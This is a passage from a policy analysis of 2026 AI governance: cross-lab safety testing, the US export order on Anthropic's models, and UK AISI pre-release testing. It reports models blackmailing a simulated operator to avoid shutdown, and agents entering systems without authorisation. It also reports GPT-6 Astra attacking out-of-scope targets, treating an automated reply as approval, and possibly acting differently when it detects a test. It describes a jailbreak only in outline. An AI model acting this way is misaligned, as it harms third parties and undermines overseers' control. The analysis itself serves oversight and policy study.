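| Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, including drug synthesis and planning attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. Every model sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down. |

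Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. A company has little commercial reason to publish that about a competitor, so the result is more believable than praise for its own products. The scores are not a fair ranking, because each company had developed its tests while working on its own models and knew better how to get good results from those models. Neither company said how many of the failures were new to the model's developer, which would be the most useful thing to know about an outside test. Customers were already using all of the models, so the exercise couldn't prevent a flawed release.

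Competition also affected cooperation between developers. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Each would query the other's models remotely and promise not to retain the other's data. The promise is presumably meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, since testers also send thousands of prompts and collect the answers. But if "data" includes those answers, testers may be unable to keep the evidence for their findings.

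A larger limitation is that the agreement would cover only models already on sale. About 95% of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic could not have tested that model under these terms. Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models before release. Amodei preferred to have independent evaluators work permanently inside each company, where they could also examine internal models.

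### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for reporting statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 23 September, according to Fladgate. Days later OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving American federal agencies.

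Australia is a close American ally and owned the system that the agent entered, yet it heard nothing for at least ten weeks. Only the months of the first two events are public, so each part of the delay can be given only as a range.

| Stage | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's discovery | 32 days | 91 days |
| From the discovery to telling Canberra | 10 days | 40 days |
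| From telling Canberra to the public announcement | 13 days | 13 days |

Better monitoring might have shortened the first stage, but no sharing agreement could have, because OpenAI can't report what it hasn't noticed. The second stage was OpenAI's choice. It may have spent the time working out what the agent had done, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports. But the Australians did not need a complete explanation to close the gap, preserve their own logs or look for similar intrusions elsewhere. European data protection law requires companies to report most personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering them, but lets them supply missing details later.

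The Forum's agreement would not have helped Australia, since it covers only exchanges between member companies. Other governments with similar portals had no warning either. There is no public evidence that American export or antitrust law prevented OpenAI from telling the Australian government sooner.

If developers had to report every incident, a ministry receiving the reports could easily overlook the serious ones. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Many of these may be trivial. A narrower rule could require developers to promptly tell any outside organisation whose systems their agents enter without permission. This would produce far fewer reports, and it would have covered the Medicare portal incident.

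## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and allied access

In spring 2026 Anthropic was gradually giving organisations in allied countries gated access to its most capable models. On 12 June the US government barred all foreigners from using the newest two, and it lifted the restriction after 18 days. The episode is the clearest test so far of what happens when a government suddenly withholds an AI model from its allies.

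### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most advanced model in April 2026, was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to Nolan (2026), the company worried that the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. But system owners could also use it to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave access only to selected defenders. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

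About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits them with finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes members in more than 15 countries, working in sectors such as healthcare, communications, power and water.

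On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards. Anthropic gave only a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer. Some press reports call both the April preview and Mythos 5 "Mythos", but Anthropic understood the order to cover only the two June models.

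### The letter of 12 June

The order began with a safety finding by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company reported this to senior officials on 11 June. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that other developers' models worried him too.

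Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

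Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This requirement applied equally to Britain, Canada and China, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

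The order was an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had no interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The State Department, which manages relations with allies, therefore did not have to agree to a decision that cut off their access.

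Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, although in theory it could have kept them running for Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking users' locations would not have helped much, since that cannot distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a sales platform or coding tool may pass on requests from foreign staff automatically. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but a company facing criminal penalties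 had little reason to guess which of its users were foreign.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lawyers immediately questioned whether Commerce had the power to issue the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But people who used Fable 5 never received its weights. A control on the weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

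To restrict ordinary users, Commerce had to treat the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which merely using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests many legislators thought BIS didn't already have that power.

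The rule on deemed exports raises a similar problem, because it applies only if somebody releases technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could argue that enough answers would allow a foreign developer to distil the model, but that probably shouldn't make a chat with Fable 5 a release. The rule similarly doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

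Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps somebody build a controlled tool for cyberattacks might itself be technology. This would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate them from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help build.

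The regulation Lutnick cited was an odd one to use for restricting allies. It lets BIS require a licence if an export might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

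On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending. The legal question matters beyond Anthropic because, if every query from abroad is an export, the testing that allies do through gated access may also need a licence.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and that Dario Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

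Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less alarming technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and, according to the company, already known. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. They included Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, an openly available Chinese model.

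Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed that the government's response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, but her judgement is still more independent than the company's own.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a claim by Semafor's unnamed sources that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

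Anthropic's account is better supported, because Anthropic names the models it compared, and anyone with access to them and the report could repeat the test. The government has not published its assessment. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had classified information, or may have feared that a small bypass would lead to a larger one. But an export control was a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same prompts without exporting anything. The order shut down everyone's access only because Anthropic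 could not tell its users apart.

### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. No classifier is perfect, so Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only those requests. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached nothing beyond them.

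After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts legitimate programming and debugging more often.

If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times could still have up to a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that its monitoring can catch people who keep trying.

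The two sides had no common way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find or obtain it?

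Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first question. It might score higher on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. A shared scale would not have settled what the government feared, but it would have made it harder for officials to call the jailbreak serious, or for the company to call it trivial, without giving reasons.

The order may also make companies less willing to report safety findings. Amazon told the government about a flaw in a partner's product, and within about a day the product was offline worldwide. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government as a result. The risk seems greatest for findings about a company's own models, which outsiders might not know about.

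### The refusal at the G7

The order came three days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Evian, France. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption to restore access for British citizens and companies. In response, an unnamed American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the purpose was to protect the technology, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026).

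An exemption is illogical only if all foreign access endangers the technology, even access by carefully chosen users. Other officials seemed to accept that foreign access need not endanger it. Diplomatic sources told Reuters, in a report quoted by Arab News, that several delegations at the same summit discussed access for "trusted partners" with Lutnick. These partners might be countries or companies. French President Emmanuel Macron also led talks on the idea with G7 leaders and technology executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

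### How the controls came off

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the listed organisations as American, so a British engineer at one of them could use Mythos 5 again, but British companies could not.

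Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so the government was relying on control over who used the model rather than on its safeguards.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had made several commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
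- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help write a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

Some of this continued Anthropic's existing work with the government. The company did not publish an agreement with deadlines or penalties, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the order added.

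| Users | Model | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| American organisations on Lutnick's list | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| The general public, worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | No date announced; Anthropic was still discussing this with the government on 30 June |

Allied defenders' access to Mythos 5 remained restricted after the controls formally ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them the model, but it was still coordinating with the government over which partners could have it.

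### GPT-5.6 and the choice of early users

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. It showed its GPT-5.6 model to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released it in late June only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

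Commerce does not seem to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. But an administration official had told Axios that any future model at Mythos level would have to go through the government first, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused a request. By 10 July, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), both companies had received the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely.

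The formal basis for this process is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the scheme.

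The June order also created a clearinghouse through which federal agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part and to give the government its reports on threats before publishing them. Anthropic did not say whether allied governments would receive any of this information. If they don't, American agencies could learn about a flaw in widely used software well before a British or Australian hospital that runs it. The clearinghouse could avoid this by sending allies warnings and patches without the working exploits.

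### How allies reacted

Allied politicians mostly treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared.

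Officials were more interested in getting access back. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) collected reactions just after Commerce lifted the controls. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos through Glasswing, and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU was also preparing a technology dialogue with Washington, but Regnier said its laws were not up for negotiation.

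Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls, so that everyone would apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. This would partly address American worries about diversion, since partners are more likely to enforce rules they helped write.

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations at the Canadian developer Cohere, described a more guarded approach. Governments would join Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and use American AI where they could, he said, but "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it benefits if governments do this.

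Some of the order's defenders also had doubts about restricting access for long. By 29 June, Sacks was warning that limits on the most advanced American models could undercut Trump's own AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### What the order prevented, and what it cost

No public evidence shows that the order stopped an attack. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. Even if a Chinese-linked group had been using the model, the shutdown would not have denied it the abilities described in Amazon's report, because other models offered them too. The order might have prevented someone from finding a more serious jailbreak during the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, but nobody had found one by 30 June. The order's more lasting benefits are the new classifier and whatever extra testing Anthropic agreed to only because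 of it.

The loss to defenders is clearer, although nobody has measured it. Security specialists, including the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, protested in an open letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". Listed American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and everyone lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

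Glasswing's first partners found about 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks. At that pace, a complete loss of access for two weeks might have delayed the discovery of about 2,500 more. The true figure was probably much lower, because Anthropic kept its other models available, presumably including Mythos Preview, and those could find many of the same flaws. But the programme was about to grow to four times its original size, so the potential loss was growing too.

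A narrower order could have avoided most of these harms. Commerce could have let vetted Glasswing partners of any nationality keep Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked on Fable 5's classifier. Jailbreaking Fable 5 was no use to people who already had Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards.

### Have customers switched?

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, especially if customers could run them on their own machines. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres and chips to worry the administration much. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported both opinions four days after the order, so they are forecasts.

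Competitors saw an opportunity. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of export-control risk, and even the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted more independence. Lawfare cites these announcements as signs of a lasting loss of trust. But they show what suppliers think customers want, and customers may not buy these alternatives.

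Washington would probably worry most about customers switching to Kimi K3, the Chinese model that critics of restrictions often mention. Published usage figures do not appear to show customers moving to it because of the June order. A rise in its use would be hard to attribute to the order, since customers might choose the model because it is cheap, capable or possible to run privately. The best evidence would be a survey of organisations that lost Fable 5 or Mythos 5, covering what they used during the shutdown and whether they went back.

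The clearest example of a substitute is the EU's use of GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. This kept the EU with an American supplier, but Commerce could restrict that supplier with the same kind of letter.

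## Allied governments as testers, 2023–2026

In September 2026, less than three months after Commerce lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had examined them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models before their release for more than two years and had found problems that the developers' own tests missed. It had no right to see any model, so it could test only with the developers' permission.

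### How the institutes got access

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first global AI safety summit, and the US Commerce Department set up its own. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. That June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported.

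Neither the American nor the British government required developers to submit their models. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, said the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to both companies. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

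Government testers usually get more access than ordinary customers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American testers access to models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards for work the companies described in autumn 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Testers who know how a safeguard works can focus on where it is likely to fail. In some tests the developer's safeguards are off, so testers can measure what the model itself can do. A developer can provide all of this through gated access without handing over the weights.

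AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two reasons for the work: governments learn about the risks, and developers get help making their systems more secure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in spring 2026.

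A weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can decline it, and the public may not find out. In May 2024 AISI would not name the models it had tested, and it does not certify any model as safe. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was already questioning how effective such testing could be.

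### Testing o1 together

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI. They published results from joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

The institutes each ran their own tests of o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models. The American institute used 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model, a difference of four challenges. It also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved. The British institute used a different set, which included challenges it had written privately, and o1 did no better on that set than the best earlier model.

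Either institute's result alone would have been somewhat misleading. The American result suggested a general advance in hacking, while the British one suggested none. Together, the results were consistent with a model that was about as good as its predecessors at most hacking but better at cryptography. The institutes would not have learned this if both had run the same 40 challenges.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

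AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, and published its results on 28 September. It gave the model a security task in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off, to see whether the model would attack targets it had not been asked to attack. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on simulated targets outside the task. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

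OpenAI had concluded almost the opposite. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI's figures.

| Tester | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
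|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Runs that went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI | Runs with a completed, unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of figures can be right, because the scenarios were different. If a developer trains its model to avoid known failures, the model will tend to do well on tests built around those failures. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

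Greater skill may explain part of AISI's result, because AISI counted completed attacks and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models did, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

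According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often customers would see it.

According to Socket, OpenAI's system card had already mentioned outside tests in which Astra attempted similar attacks, although the launch announcement left them out. Those tests may have been AISI's. AISI had also seen another developer's model do something similar in July, and it drew on past incidents to design the test. On 28 September it added a measured rate and a comparison with older models, which showed that the problem had grown in a model its developer described as better behaved.

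### An accident at the institute

A second tester can also cause accidents. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents under test had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations.

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. According to OpenAI, the institute gave the agents live internet access so they could work as a human attacker would, and disabled the model's cyber classifiers. It had told the agents which networks were in scope. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes two of them to Sol, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5.

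The incident supports the American case for limiting who tests a dangerous model before release. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests that summer, so keeping models away from AISI would not have removed the danger. A developer could instead require any tester, foreign or domestic, to disconnect its test systems from the internet. AISI published an account of its security changes on 1 October and said some work remained.

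### The American centre stops publishing

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented that month's executive order on pre-release access. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The account comes from unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still testing models internally for the government. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

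The halt has a reasonable security justification, since attackers could learn from a detailed public assessment which model to use and for what. But CAISI could have safely published a summary without those details, and its public reports were the easiest way for allies without a testing agreement to learn what it had found.

The halt may not have been complete. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Perhaps officials objected less to a report that made American models look good, or perhaps the British were free to publish findings that the Americans could not.

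CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST was its acting director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and notes that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

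Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Either could happen, but allies can't easily judge an unpublished assessment by a body whose independence is in doubt.

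### Britain loses its early access

In early September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest model for selected organisations. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic did not tell AISI why.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter of 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He did not mention Mythos 5.1. De Zoete later wrote to Byrne and tried to reassure the committee by pointing out that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, as Mint reported. This was true, but AISI could not learn much from Astra about the dangers of a different company's model.

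The likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

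Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the government to extend access to others, including international partners, as quickly as possible. Anthropic would not comment on Politico's report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September as a second loss for AISI that month, although neither company confirmed withholding them.

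News outlets disagree about whether this was a request or an order. Stan and Mint follow Politico in calling it a request. Bloomberg wrote that the administration "told" the companies to withhold their models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it both a ban and a request, and Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" it. Nobody has published a letter or named a legal power behind it, so "request" is the safer word. But Anthropic had good reason to comply, because in June it had lost two products worldwide within hours after officials failed to persuade it to withdraw one of them.

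### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to Butcher, AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that neither the companies nor Trump's spokespeople immediately commented.

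Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said anyone relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The two governments published no agreement, so Britain's access seems to depend on the same kind of informal understanding that failed in September.

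AISI did get access to models, at least OpenAI's. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, as OpenAI confirmed in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building and had expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

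Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons not to assume that real companies would be as easy to breach. The models' safeguards were off, and no security team was defending the network. A configuration mistake by AISI also gave the models a better starting position than intended.

Even so, the result was useful to British defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, had helped AISI review the network's design. It responded to the result by urging organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they can't be monitored properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC admitted that none of this advice was new. The public warning came on 1 December, about two weeks after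 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after it released GPT-6 Astra. Early testing can give an allied government advance warning, but ordinary companies benefit only if the government passes it on.

### Should American systems come first?

The case for patching American systems first is strongest when a model can find serious unpatched flaws. Each extra group with access could leak those flaws, or lose control of the model, as AISI did in July. The American government also has a particular duty to protect American hospitals and power stations, and it may reasonably want to know what a model can do before even a friendly foreign government does.

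These arguments justify briefly keeping the details of an unrepaired flaw from most people, but they are less convincing as reasons to stop AISI from testing the model. AISI's testers work mainly on simulated networks, and they could agree to report any real flaw only to the software's maker until it was fixed. Refusing them access does nothing to stop criminals or hostile states from finding the same flaws by other means.

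Fixing software flaws in the United States also protects allies only partly. If an American agency gets a widely used program repaired, a British hospital can install the same update. But many weaknesses come from how an organisation has set up its own systems. An American review would miss most of these, and the organisation's own staff have to find and fix them. Two British government pilots used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit.

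How much a delay matters depends on the release date. Under the June executive order, developers may give the US government access to a model up to 30 days before release. In a hypothetical case where each institute needs 20 days for testing and both start 30 days before release, both finish with ten days to spare. If the British institute has to wait for the American one to finish, its tests end ten days after release, when any customer can use the model. A short American review would do much less damage, but officials did not publish a time limit in September.

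Nobody has shown that the September restriction led to an attack. The restriction became public only 17 days before its reported reversal, although AISI had missed testing Mythos 5.1 earlier in the month. AISI also kept publishing work on models it had already tested. In late November, an AI-assisted attack disabled many of the British welfare department's online services for days. That attack shows how much harm such attacks can do to Britain, but there is no evidence that earlier testing would have prevented it.

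The greater harm from excluding Britain is probably to the testing itself. Without AISI, the Americans would depend more heavily on a small centre with no permanent head, the security agencies and whatever evaluators the companies choose to admit. GPT-6 Astra illustrates the risk, because the developer's encouraging result looked quite different in a test designed by somebody else. Letting both institutes test at the same time, with a short embargo on the details of unrepaired flaws, would give American defenders most of the protection they want while preserving the second opinion.

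### Norway and the G20

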